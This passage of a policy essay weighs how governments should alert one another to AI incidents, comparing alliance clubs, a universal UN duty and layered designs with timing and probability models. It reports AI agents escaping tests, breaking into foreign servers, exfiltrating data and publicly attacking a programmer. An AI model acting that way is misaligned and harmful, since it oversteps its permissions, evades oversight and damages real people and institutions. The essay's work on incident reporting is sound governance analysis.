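| Five Eyes | Australia, Canada, New Zealand, United Kingdom, United States |
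| International Network | Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States (and the European Union) |
| Paris declaration | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom |
| San Francisco Declaration | Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, United Arab Emirates, United Kingdom, United States |

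Together these clubs have 19 member states, or 43 counting every member of the European Union. The other 150 of the United Nations' 193 members belong to none of them.

Many of those 150 are poorly placed to discover an intrusion themselves, which can take considerable skill, as the United Kingdom's experience shows. On 28 July 2026 the security team at its AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers leaving the institute's research systems. Agents under test were acting against real people and organisations, and the team contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, according to the institute's *Incident Report*. A country without such a team might never find out that it had been targeted.

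Clubs work because members share secrets with governments that can protect them and favor partners that have something to offer in return. For the same reasons, clubs tend to exclude poorer countries. A health ministry with two computer technicians would struggle to protect secrets or offer much in return, although it may need the warning most. Sierra Leone is the only low-income country among the Paris signatories, and Kenya is the only member of the International Network that is not rich.

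Defenders of clubs reply that membership can expand, and the Budapest Convention is good evidence that it can, though slowly. The convention gained about 75 parties between 2004 and 2025, or between three and four a year. At that rate, the remaining 113 or so members of the United Nations would need more than 30 years to join. The existing parties also control who enters, because a country outside the Council of Europe that did not help draft the convention can join only if all of them consent to inviting it.

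The AI clubs are too new to show a trend. The published list of Paris signatories grew from six states to nine within a day, while the International Network had the same ten members in July 2026 as when it began in November 2024.

An alert club may also have less reason to grow than a police network. Each new party to the Budapest Convention gave French or American investigators another country where they could have evidence preserved, which benefited existing members. A new member of an alert club would mostly receive alerts, though existing members would benefit from admitting a country with large data centres, since they might need its help to shut down a runaway AI system. They would gain much less from admitting a country that was likely to be only a victim, and each extra recipient would make a leak more likely.

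## The case for a duty to notify every state

Almost every country uses the same few AI models and much of the same software, so an incident could harm any of them. Under a universal duty to notify, every government could receive alerts without first persuading a group of states to admit it.

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, expects models to come from only a couple of places while "the risk can travel anywhere", according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). For example, programmers all over the world download Ruby code from a public library called RubyGems. OpenAI has confirmed that its agents were involved in an incident there in May 2026, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. If an agent corrupted a popular piece of code in such a library,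 the damage could reach banks and ministries in countries that have never signed an AI declaration. Criminals can also download openly released models and use them against victims anywhere.

A sender may also be unable to guess who needs the warning. Before the Medicare breach, an official in Washington choosing recipients in advance would have had little reason to think of an Australian health insurer.

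### What endangered states are owed

The moral argument is that anyone who knows about a danger owes a warning to the people exposed to it, particularly if those people had no say in creating it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres raised the issue of consent in July 2026 at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, where he described AI as an experiment on whole societies "without a plan and without consent" (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). He later noted that 111 of the countries at that meeting had never before taken part in any discussion of AI, according to allAfrica (2026). By this argument, a country with no computer specialists has the same claim to a warning as the United Kingdom, even if it can offer nothing in return.

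International law already contains a version of this duty. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in the Corfu Channel, off Albania, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1949 that Albania must have known about the minefield and so should have notified shipping in general and warned the approaching warships. In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission drafted articles on hazardous activities that cause harm across borders. Under one of them, a state where an emergency begins should promptly notify the states likely to be affected. The articles are not a treaty, and nobody has tested them or the ruling on a runaway AI agent.

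These precedents oblige a government to warn those in danger, which may not mean every state. If an AI agent has broken into one Australian server and stopped, the government has a moral duty to warn Australia and perhaps nobody else. The moral argument supports a duty to notify every state when the danger is spreading or the government cannot tell who is exposed. This is likely to be common in AI incidents, since the same agent can try the same method on thousands of systems.

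### What more observers would add

The practical argument is that more observers will notice more incidents. Suppose an AI agent is attacking computers in every country, and each state has a probability *p* of noticing it in a given week. If states notice independently, the chance that at least one of *n* states notices it that week is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each of the 43 states that belong to at least one of the clubs described above had a 2% chance of catching the agent that week, together they would have a 58% chance. Adding the other 150 states would raise the total to 69%, even if each had only a 0.2% chance because most have weaker security teams. These probabilities are invented, and the calculation overstates the totals by treating the states' chances as independent, since states that rely on the same security products will tend to miss the same attacks. But the example shows that even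 poorly equipped observers can help if there are enough of them.

The incidents of 2026 give the argument some support. OpenAI's agents were involved at RubyGems in May, in Australia in June and at Hugging Face in July, where Stanciuc reports that they took about 17,600 actions over five days. Each victim held evidence about how such agents behave. If the others had received an early alert about the first incident, they might have known what to look for in their logs. However, victims can report only the breaches they detect, and Australia did not notice its own.

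Outside states also need a reason to report what they see. A technician at a Zambian ministry might find strange traffic on the ministry's network. Reporting it would take time, could embarrass the minister and might reveal how weak the ministry's defences are. If Zambia has never received a warning from anyone else, its government could reasonably decide to keep quiet.

Including Zambia would remove that grievance, but it might not be enough. A universal system has to warn even states that never report anything, which a club could exclude, so each government could be tempted to wait for others to report. A secretariat could reduce that temptation by offering technical help to any state that reports an incident, which would give poorer governments an immediate benefit. The moral argument avoids this problem because it does not depend on the recipient giving anything back.

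### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

Several people presented ideas for incident reporting at a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026. France, which held the presidency that month, had convened the meeting, which Stanciuc describes as the Council's first to focus specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Australia's prime minister disclosed the Medicare breach the same day (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026).

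Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, asked for "a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism" in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*. He presented both as ways of making companies accountable, with developers required to monitor and report all security incidents. He did not propose that a government receiving such a report should have to warn other governments. Still, such a duty would first need a common definition, because states cannot agree on a trigger for alerts until they agree on what an incident is.

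The heads of three AI companies also spoke, and Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises their proposals. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted accurate and rapid systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could share information about new vulnerabilities and threats. A club of allies could satisfy both requests. Dario Amodei of Anthropic came closer to proposing a universal duty. He called for common global standards for testing models and a notification system for AI incidents significant to global security, but he apparently did not specify who would have to notify whom.

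Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, one of the victims, suggested that developers should have to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. These would help defenders everywhere, but attackers could also learn from them how to repeat the intrusion.

The United States opposed new international controls. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. He also said that worries about losing control of AI did not justify constraining its development through a new global structure, as ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports.

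China's ambassador, Fu Cong, sounded more favourable. He called for better emergency response and cross-border cooperation, with the UN as the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). He objected to exclusive "small circles" in technology and invited more countries to join the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based intergovernmental body that China has promoted. None of this committed China to notify anyone of an incident, and two days later it agreed to a channel with the United States alone.

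### Guterres's call for a framework within a year

Unlike the Council, Guterres set a deadline. On 23 November, at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, he urged UN member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also asked for more transparency about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from each other.

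The proposed framework does not include a duty to notify. According to allAfrica, it consists of shared safety measures; common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards; basic transparency requirements; independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models; and support for countries that need help applying these measures. Member states could add an alert rule to the transparency requirements, but Guterres did not ask them to. He spoke of learning from incidents, which could happen months after an emergency had ended.

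It is also unclear how much the framework could oblige anyone to do. Before the summit, Gill described it as something countries could use to build their own safety institutions, not as a treaty or regulation. Guterres repeated the call to the Security Council on 24 November, again with no notification duty as reported in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so a successor will have to pursue it for most of the year.

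Some governments want to begin with smaller steps. According to a United Nations transcript, Costa Rica has proposed that states work on shared terminology and compatible incident reporting before the Global Dialogue meets again in 2027.

### The list of cyber contacts that already exists

The UN's Global Points of Contact Directory, which opened in May 2024, is the nearest thing to a universal alert network for AI. It lists officials whom other governments can contact about serious cyber incidents. A UN working group on cybersecurity agreed to create it in 2022 and settled the details in 2023.

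Each participating state may name a diplomatic contact, usually in its foreign ministry, and a technical one, such as a member of its national cybersecurity team. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs keeps the names on a protected website. More than 110 governments had joined by 2025. That is far more than belong to any of the AI clubs, but about 80 UN members had not joined.

Every six months the office tests the directory by sending a "ping" message that asks the listed contacts to reply, which reveals dead addresses and officials who have changed jobs. It has also organised simulation exercises in which contacts practise communicating about an incident. These tests are useful because a contact list goes out of date quickly, but a reply to a routine message does not prove that someone would answer in the middle of the night or know what to do next.

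If OpenAI had told the American government about the Medicare breach, a US official could have used a directory like this to find the right people in Canberra, and the warning would not have sat in a public inbox. OpenAI could not have used the directory itself, because it is only for governments.

The directory imposes very few obligations. States join voluntarily and decide what to share. A member that discovers an AI agent attacking hospitals abroad does not have to tell anyone, and a member that receives a question does not have to give a useful answer. Unlike the centre of a hub-and-spoke design, the UN office does not forward alerts, so a government that wanted to warn every member would have to contact each one itself.

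The UN's guidance on responsible behaviour in cyberspace, which a group of government experts agreed in 2021, recommends that a state under attack notify the state from which the attack is coming. But in an AI emergency, the state where the system was developed may know about the danger first, and would then need to warn the states at risk. The directory could carry both kinds of message, but states would need a new agreement to make the second kind compulsory.

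### Objections to telling everyone

An alert to every government would reach those that run hacking operations, such as North Korea's, and could show them an unrepaired flaw. Supporters reply that most recipients do not need a description of the flaw. A hospital can disconnect a product or block an address without knowing exactly how an AI agent got in. The sender could tell everyone immediately what to disconnect or block, and publish the technical details once a repair was available.

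The reply is strongest when an attack is already under way, because the attacker knows a method that the victims do not. It is weaker when researchers have found a flaw that nobody has used. Skilled hackers would know where to look from the name of the affected product alone, and AI systems can help them search. The sender may then have good reason to wait for a repair before alerting anyone outside a small group, so a universal duty would need an exception for unused flaws.

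If each of the 193 members sent just two mistaken alerts a year, every government would receive 384 from the others, more than one a day. Small security teams would soon stop reading them. But a high standard of proof would delay real warnings, and a doubtful alert can still be worth acting on. If an alert has a 10% chance of being correct, checking the logs makes sense whenever the check costs less than a tenth of the damage it could prevent.

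Altman's request for classification as well as speed suggests a solution. Senders could grade each alert by severity and confidence, and the secretariat could mark the few that require immediate action and withdraw any that proved wrong. The grading would need technical staff whom governments trusted, and it is not part of the job of the UN office that runs the cyber directory.

Any agreement among 193 governments can take years. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) reports that at the September meeting Russia insisted that states should decide on controls nationally and that any dialogue should proceed by consensus. One reluctant government could therefore delay a common rule for a long time.

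However, governments need consensus only to set up the system. After that, each could send an alert without asking the others. Governments have also agreed faster after a disaster, adopting a convention on notifying nuclear accidents five months after Chernobyl in 1986. But Liberia's ambassador argued at the Security Council that states should not wait for a collapse before organising a defence (The News International, *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*, 2026). In the meantime, willing states could use the cyber directory for AI alerts, since joining it required no treaty.

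Gill, citing the World Bank, said high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries only six. There are about 25 low-income countries, so most of them have no team. A detailed technical message to one of their ministries might achieve nothing.

Yet some useful responses are simple. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados told the Bridgetown summit that governments should be able to cut off access to a frontier model in an emergency, and that this power should be a condition of buying the model. A small state with such a "kill switch" would mainly need to know when to use it. An alert could also recommend an equally simple step, such as taking a database offline for two days.

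For anything harder, the warning would have to come with help. The UN supports a network of 27 centres that train people in AI across five regions, and Guterres has proposed a global fund for the same purpose, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026). Training is valuable but slow, and a government under attack would need engineers within hours. A universal duty without an emergency team would therefore help rich countries more than poor ones. Poor countries would still be better off than with no warning, because a government that knows it has been attacked can ask a neighbour for help.

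The most serious objection to a universal duty is probably American resistance. If the United States refused to join, the duty would miss many of the most important incidents, however many other governments signed. Judging by Kratsios's speech, the United States is unlikely to accept a new international body with power over American developers.

Supporters can point out that notification is a much smaller demand than control. A government could tell others about an accident without giving them any say over how its companies train or release models. American officials do not object to alerts in principle. Bessent had offered China a mutual notification system three days before Kratsios spoke, as Stanciuc reported at the time. The United States has also accepted a similar duty for another dangerous technology by joining the nuclear notification convention.

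Under the offer to China, the United States would know who was receiving its warnings and what it would get in return. Under a universal duty, it would have to inform governments that could offer it very little, including some it considers hostile. Promising only short notices without technical details would make the duty less burdensome and might be the most the United States would accept, though there is little sign so far that it would agree even to that.

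## The case for combining the layers, and how an alert would pass between them

An AI emergency may call for a private conversation and a general warning on the same day. In May 2017 WannaCry, a program that locked files for ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. According to Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026), some British hospital trusts shut down their own systems because they had not received central advice early enough. If an AI agent spread as fast, the governments best placed to explain it would want to talk privately, allied engineers would want to compare logs, and a hundred health ministries would need to know what to switch off.

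No single channel suits all of this work, and supporters of a combined design expect each channel to make the others more useful. Chatham House argues that large multilateral meetings are too slow for an emergency but can settle common terms and limits beforehand, which diplomats can then use on a private line. A second channel also means a warning may still arrive if a rival does not pick up or a secretariat is slow.

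### Proposals so far

Several writers have proposed parts of a combined design, but no published proposal appears to be complete. The closest is probably Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like*. It responds to an episode that began in December 2025, when the chatbot Grok produced thousands of sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented, some of them children. The article calls for national AI safety institutes, including China's, to form a rapid response network and be required to exchange incident data within 24 to 48 hours whenever harm crosses a border. Major economies would also sign bilateral and multilateral notification agreements, and a regulator that received a notice would have to do whatever its own laws allowed. A global agency would follow.

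This proposal has all three layers, but the universal one would come last, and until then a country without an institute would have no clear place in it. The Grok case also supports only part of the argument, because a duty to respond would have helped more than an alert. Malaysia and Indonesia banned the chatbot, and Britain, France, India and Brazil each took steps of their own. These governments already knew about the images but had no way to act together, so the company could restrict Grok country by country, only where the law required it.

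Chatham House recommends private back-channels between decision-makers, rapid-response teams of experts from allied countries, and protocols at the UN's technology office for cross-border AI incidents. It also recommends regional crisis hubs and shared forensic facilities for states with fewer specialists. The experts convened by The Future Society wanted secure cross-border channels and national systems that can connect without being identical. These proposals cover every layer, but none includes a rule for passing a message from one layer to the next. The US-China channel and the Paris declaration also lack one.

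Anyone designing a combined system today would therefore have to draw most of the rules for connecting the layers from cybersecurity, intelligence and arms control. The exception is the trigger, which AI researchers have worked on in detail.

### Which incidents trigger an alert

With a good trigger, a duty officer can decide at any hour whether to send an alert. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria, which an assessor applies in order.

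| Criterion | Question for the assessor |
|---|---|
| 1. AI causation | Did AI help to cause the incident, and how sure is that? |
| 2. Scope | Does an existing rule exclude it, for example because the system is military? |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did an AI system help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal a model, or did the developer lose control? |
| 4. Pattern | Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents, so that they belong together? |
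| 5. Harm | Has recognised harm occurred, and does it reach level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic)? |
| 6. Spread | Does containing it require other countries' help? |
| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country harm others? |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrow escape reveal a fault that other systems or countries share? |

The alert process does not cover an incident if AI did not help to cause it or if an exclusion applies. Weapons assistance, a stolen model or a loss of control triggers full international mobilisation immediately, even if no one has confirmed harm. International health rules similarly require a report of even a single case of smallpox. Most other incidents trigger full mobilisation only if they cause severe harm that is spreading across borders. Near misses and milder cross-border incidents lead only to a notice that offers information or help.

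The team then applied the criteria to ten documented incidents. Five warranted full mobilisation: a state-sponsored espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude, the Grok images, psychological harm among chatbot users, and two Russian-linked disinformation operations. Two warranted the milder notice. In one, researchers opened an exposed database of a platform for AI agents in under three minutes, and in the other, a coding agent publicly attacked a programmer who rejected its work. The criteria ruled out the other three: a suspected ricin plot with no confirmed AI role, military targeting systems, and OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting.

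The criteria worked best for sudden, severe incidents in which AI had a clear role, and less well for harm that builds up slowly. About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, but no single conversation would count as an international incident. For both this case and the Grok images, Gomez and colleagues grouped many small events together under the fourth criterion. They also report that neither case reached level 4 in any one category of harm, so it is not fully clear how the two passed the severity test.

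Ten incidents are a small sample, and the people who judged the results also wrote the criteria. They acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. They worked from the rules as of April 2026, before the summer's intrusions.

Their criticism of existing laws is easier to check. The EU AI Act and SB 53, California's law on advanced models, mostly apply only after harm is confirmed. They assess incidents one at a time and treat continuing harm as a single event. Some of their thresholds are also hard to apply or badly set. An official can hardly establish overnight whether an incident infringed fundamental rights under EU law. SB 53's numbers are clear but high. An incident has to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy over $1 billion of property, so a breach that affected 10,000 users would not count. The EU's rules for financial firms use more moderate thresholds,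 including 100,000 affected clients, a disruption of more than 24 hours, or effects in two member states. An AI alert trigger could use similar thresholds.

The Medicare breach would have met the third criterion if an unauthorised break-in by an agent counts as a loss of control. Otherwise, it would probably have produced a milder notice as a near miss. Australia would have received a warning either way, but only after OpenAI found the breach in its records. Gomez and Machado's *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* makes the same point as a general rule that a trigger works only if the person applying it has the data.

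This matters even more when a government passes on an ally's alert, because it will rarely know how much harm the incident has done elsewhere. A forwarding trigger should therefore depend on facts in the alert itself. For example, a club could be required to inform the universal layer whenever an agent has entered systems outside the club or the sender cannot rule that out.

### Sequential release, parallel release and deadlines

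In sequential release, each layer finishes its consultations before the next receives any information, while in parallel release all layers receive the alert at once, but with different amounts of detail. A hypothetical case shows how much the choice can matter.

Suppose a company in State A runs an AI agent that escapes from a test and breaks into servers abroad. State A has a bilateral link with its rival, State B, and belongs to a club of allies. Some of the servers are in State D, which is outside both arrangements. The company's first report shows that the intrusions are abroad but not in which countries, so State A doesn't yet know to call State D. The table shows how many hours have passed by the end of each step.

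| Step | Duration in hours | Sequential release | Parallel release | Bare warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company tells State A's government | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| State A calls State B | 1 | 7 | – | – |
| States A and B consult | 12 | 19 | – | – |
| State A circulates the alert in the club | 3 | 22 | – | – |
| The club consults | 24 | 46 | – | – |
| The secretariat checks the alert | 12 | 58 | 18 | – |
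| The secretariat broadcasts it to every state | 2 | 60 | 20 | 8 |

State D receives the warning after 60 hours under sequential release and after 20 under parallel release, which lets the private talks continue without holding up the secretariat. If the secretariat sends a bare warning without checking it, State D receives it after eight hours. Consultations take 36 of the 60 hours, so faster equipment would barely help. A program that spread like WannaCry would have infected most of its victims before the sequential warning arrived.

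Six hours for the company's report is optimistic by the standards of 2026, though realistic for the nuclear industry. American nuclear plants have deadlines that range from one to 24 hours for notifying their regulator, depending on severity, according to *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025). If a company took 83 days, as OpenAI did in the Medicare case, saving 52 hours later would make little difference.

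State A has good reasons to call State B first. State B's armed forces may already be asking whether State A has attacked, and a general broadcast could look evasive. But the call takes only an hour. If State A released the bare warning right after it, State D would have the warning after nine hours. The long delay comes from waiting for the talks to end.

The secretariat's twelve hours of checking are harder to dismiss, because a false warning could lead a hospital to disconnect its systems needlessly. Suppose *p* is the chance that the warning is correct, *X* is the damage the agent does in State D each hour, and *Y* is the damage done by disconnecting needlessly. State D does better to act on the unchecked warning at hour 8 than to wait for the checked one at hour 20 when 12*pX* is greater than (1 − *p*)*Y*. If the warning is as likely to be right as wrong, State D should disconnect at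 once unless a needless disconnection would do more damage than twelve hours of intrusion. The secretariat cannot know *X* and *Y* for 193 countries. It could send the warning immediately, marked as unconfirmed, and let each government decide.

A time limit is a compromise between sequential and parallel release. State A might have ten hours for private consultations from when its government learned of the incident. The bare warning would then go out automatically, and State D would hear after 18 hours. Security researchers use a similar rule when they give a software maker a fixed period to repair a flaw before they publish it.

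Someone other than State A has to enforce the deadline. For example, State A could deposit a short warning with the secretariat when it first calls State B. The secretariat would release the text at the deadline unless State A explained in writing why the danger had passed. However, State A might put off the call to avoid making the deposit. If the time were counted from the company's report, investigators could later detect such a delay by checking when the report arrived.

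### What the next layer may read

Under originator control, a recipient can't pass on an alert without the sender's permission, however quickly the alert arrived. Governments have good reasons for this rule. An ally would share fewer intercepted messages if it weren't sure that its sources would stay secret. In an AI emergency, though, the rule lets the sender stop the recipient from warning anyone else.

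States could soften the veto by agreeing, when they join, that recipients may always pass on a few basic facts, such as the affected product, the signs of an intrusion and the steps to take. A milder version would treat several hours of silence as consent to share. Recipients could also remain free to report whatever their own engineers had found. These exceptions might make State A more guarded on the private line, but the loss should be small if the basic facts don't reveal how State A learned of the danger.

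The Traffic Light Protocol is a simpler tool for the same problem. Cybersecurity teams put one of its labels on a message to show how widely recipients may share it. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association, maintains the protocol, whose current version has five labels.

| Label | Who may read the message |
|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals who receive it |
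| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| AMBER | The same people, and clients of the organisation who need to know |
| GREEN | The recipient's wider professional community, but not the public |
| CLEAR | Anyone |

State A might mark its call to State B as RED, the technical report to its club as AMBER and the warning to every state as GREEN or CLEAR. Many national cybersecurity teams already know these labels, so they would need little training to use them in a new alert system. Governments would have to agree on a few details of what the labels allow, such as whether a ministry that receives an AMBER message may tell a private hospital. More importantly, the labels permit sharing but don't require it. A club could hold a GREEN alert indefinitely without breaking the protocol, so a combined design also needs a forwarding trigger and a deadline.

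When the full alert must stay secret, the sender can write a cleared summary. American intelligence agencies do this with a "tear line", a mark in a report that separates the secret text from a version for wider release. In the invented case, the summary could name the type of server under attack, list the network addresses to block, and give the level of confidence and a contact. It would leave out any intelligence source and the flaw that let the agent in. State A should write the summary at the same time as the full report, because starting it after the consultations would add more hours to the delay.

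A summary can also contain too little detail to help. Services Australia could not have repaired the Medicare portal with only a list of addresses to block. A known victim should therefore get the full description, whichever layer it belongs to. Once State A's investigators have traced the servers to State D, they can send the full description to State D without sending it to the other outside states.

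Someone other than the sender could also prepare the summary. The Future Society recommends trusted intermediaries that would collect sensitive reports from companies and governments and share them in anonymous or combined form. This would suit lessons about repeated faults better than emergencies, unless the intermediary had staff on duty at night.

### Repeated and mistaken alerts

With several channels running, State D may hear about the same incident from a neighbour in the club, from the secretariat and from the company. If all three are repeating one unverified report, its officials could easily mistake them for independent confirmations. To prevent this, the first sender could give the incident a reference number, and anyone passing the alert on would keep the number and say whether they had evidence of their own. Software flaws already carry shared catalogue numbers, partly so that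 different teams can tell they are discussing the same flaw.

The number would also help with corrections. If State A discovers that its agent never left the test environment, the correction has to reach everyone who received the warning. In a nested design, a busy official may forward the warning but forget the correction, and a hospital in State D could keep its servers offline for days as a result. A central body with one mailing list can more easily send both messages to the same people.

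Criminals might also forge an alert to make hospitals or banks disconnect their systems. A faster alert system is more exposed to forgery because recipients have less time to check that an alert is real. They need a channel where they can trust the sender's identity, which requires equipment, staff and regular tests.

### One desk for every layer

The experience of the US Nuclear Risk Reduction Center suggests that a small government could run all three layers from one duty room. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to open such centers in the State Department and the Soviet defense ministry, to exchange the notices their arms treaties required. By 2023 the American center served 13 agreements and more than 50 foreign partners, according to Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*. The center listed six working languages in 2020. It is now called the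 National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, and its subjects include international cyber incidents, according to Gamberini (2024), *INSS visits National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center*.

The desk's traffic in 2022 came from all three kinds of channel. The table shows its five busiest agreements that year.

| Kind of channel | Agreement | Messages received | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two states | New START, on US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons | 891 | 1,182 |
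| A group of states | Vienna Document, on military activities in Europe and Central Asia | 1,561 | 36 |
| A group of states | Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe | 844 | 55 |
| Open to every state | Chemical Weapons Convention | 77 | 122 |
| Open to every state | Hague Code of Conduct, on ballistic missiles | 66 | 114 |

According to the U.S. Nuclear Risk Reduction Center's *NRRC Watch Center*, the desk uses a shared network for the European agreements, a link to the chemical weapons organisation in The Hague, and e-mail to a central contact in Vienna for the Hague Code. The same watch officers handle all three routes.

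Staff at the desk can work quickly because governments have settled the formats in advance, so an ordinary notice needs no fresh approval from senior officials. They also test the line to Moscow with a live contact every two hours. They can write a free-form message for unusual events. On 11 September 2001, when the Pentagon's link was down, the deputy secretary of state used the desk to tell Russia that the American military alert was not directed against it.

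A near-disaster in 1995 shows why it matters which office receives the message. Norwegian scientists told the Russian foreign ministry that they were about to launch a research rocket, but the notice never reached the defence ministry. Russian radar operators saw what looked like a missile, and President Boris Yeltsin put the country's strategic forces on high alert. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think a notice through the Russian center would have prevented the scare, which is plausible because the center was inside the defence ministry. Australia lost nine days in a similar way when OpenAI's email went to a public inbox.

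The American desk sends each notice to the recipients named in the relevant agreement. It shows that one office can serve several layers, but it is not a precedent for moving an alert from one layer to another. A joint desk would at least make such transfers easier, because the officer who received a club alert could also send the cleared summary to the secretariat.

Elmgren and Koh suggest running the American end of their proposed US-China line as a similar center, with a State Department director and a technical deputy. They would also use separate procedures for routine information-sharing, incident notification and emergency response, so that an urgent message is not overlooked among ordinary ones. Even one desk is a burden for a small state, because keeping one officer on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes at least five people working 40 hours each, before holidays or illness.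 Neighboring states could share a desk at one of Chatham House's regional hubs.

### How much a second route helps

In the invented case, suppose that State D can receive a warning only through the inner layers. State A has to raise the matter with State B, the two have to agree to tell the club, and the club has to agree to tell the secretariat. If each step is optional and happens 80% of the time, the warning gets through only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51), even though each group of officials may feel that it nearly always shares information.

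If a universal duty also requires State A to notify the secretariat directly, and State A honours it 60% of the time, State D misses the warning only when both routes fail. If the routes fail independently, the chance of that is 0.49 × 0.4, or about 0.20. The warning therefore arrives about 80% of the time, compared with 51% through the first route alone and 60% through the second. This improvement is the best argument for combining the layers.

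The private channels could also make State A less likely to warn all states directly, because it may feel that telling its rival and its allies is enough. If direct reporting falls from 60% to 20%, the warning reaches State D 61% of the time, barely more than the 60% that the duty would achieve on its own. If direct reporting falls below about 18%, State D would be better off without the private channels.

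Even these figures are too favourable, because the routes are not independent. Both begin with a call from State A, and if State A wants to hide an embarrassing accident, it will call neither State B nor the secretariat. Suppose it hides one incident in five. Those incidents make up all of the 20% of cases in which it does not make the first call, and some of the cases in which it ignores the universal duty. The last column of the table allows for this overlap.

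| Design | Warning arrives if the routes are independent | Warning arrives if State A hides one incident in five on both routes |
|---|---|---|
| Three optional handovers only | 51% | 51% |
| Direct duty only, honoured 60% of the time | 60% | 60% |
| Both | 80% | 73% |
| Both, with direct reporting down to 20% | 61% | 58% |

In the second row from the bottom, State A is willing to talk in 80% of cases. In those cases, the two later handovers succeed 64% of the time and State A honours the direct duty 75% of the time, so the overall chance that at least one route works is 0.8 × (1 − 0.36 × 0.25) = 0.73. Improving either route cannot raise this above 80% while State A alone controls the information. If direct reporting falls to 20%, the combined design does worse than the duty alone.

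Although the percentages are invented, the weakness they illustrate is real. A second route helps most when it begins with someone other than State A. The company could copy its report to the secretariat, or State B could have the right to notify the secretariat itself. If the company copied its report in half of the cases that State A tried to hide, the 73% would rise to at least 83%. However, Gomez and colleagues point out that developers usually see a danger first and have the least institutional incentive to report it. Giving State B the right to notify the secretariat would also conflict with originator control.

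### Substitution

The fall in direct reporting is an example of substitution, in which states with a private channel tend to stop using the one that serves everyone. The idea draws on political science research into overlapping institutions. In *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004), Kal Raustiala and David Victor examined how several treaties and organisations governed seeds and plant genes at once, with none of them in charge. They called this arrangement a regime complex. Governments in a regime complex can take an issue to whichever body suits them best, and the resulting rules may conflict.

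Robert Keohane and Victor were more optimistic in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011), arguing that a loose set of institutions can adapt more easily than one comprehensive treaty and can suit different problems and groups of countries. Such a set is often a realistic choice when governments disagree too much for a single agreement. They also thought it should meet standards such as accountability and fairness, which it does not do automatically.

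Neither work deals with emergency alerts, but Keohane and Victor's argument supports starting with several partial channels while the United States opposes a global body. Raustiala and Victor's argument suggests that governments may then choose whichever channel suits them. A government with bad news can tell a rival, its allies or the whole world, and it will usually be least comfortable telling the whole world. It may also argue that telling its allies fulfilled its duty.

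Private channels could also encourage wider reporting. A government that has already written an alert for its allies needs little extra time to send a summary to everyone, and trained staff get into the habit of reporting. The American center's records fit this view. Between 2017 and 2022, its notices under the Hague Code rose from 46 a year to 114, while it continued to send Russia more than 1,000 a year under New START. The overlap between agreements also kept the line in use after Russia suspended New START in February 2023, because both governments still sent launch notices through the centers under an older agreement.

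But these notices are routine, and announcing a planned missile launch does not embarrass a country. A report that a leading company has lost control of its agent would be much harder to send, and substitution is most likely for this kind of message.

The rules linking the channels could make a club less tempted to keep alerts to itself. An agreement could state that alerting a rival or an ally never fulfils the duty to inform everyone. It could also require each club to tell the secretariat every year how many alerts it had circulated and how many it had passed on. Outside states would then know if a club had stopped sharing, even without learning what the withheld alerts contained.

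### A hub or nested rings

The choice between a hub-and-spoke design and a nested one affects how well the system does on all four tests: speed, reach, protection of secrets and willingness to report. The figures below come from the invented case, and the nested design in the table includes no duty to report directly to the secretariat.

| Test | Hub-and-spoke design | Nested design |
|---|---|---|
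| Speed | Every state hears after 8 hours, or 20 with checks | State B hears after 7 hours, the club after 22 and State D after 60 |
| Reach | Every member hears if State A reports, which it does 60% of the time | State D hears 51% of the time |
| Protection of secrets | All 193 governments see the same text, so the sender has to leave out sensitive details | Each circle can receive as much detail as the sender trusts it with |
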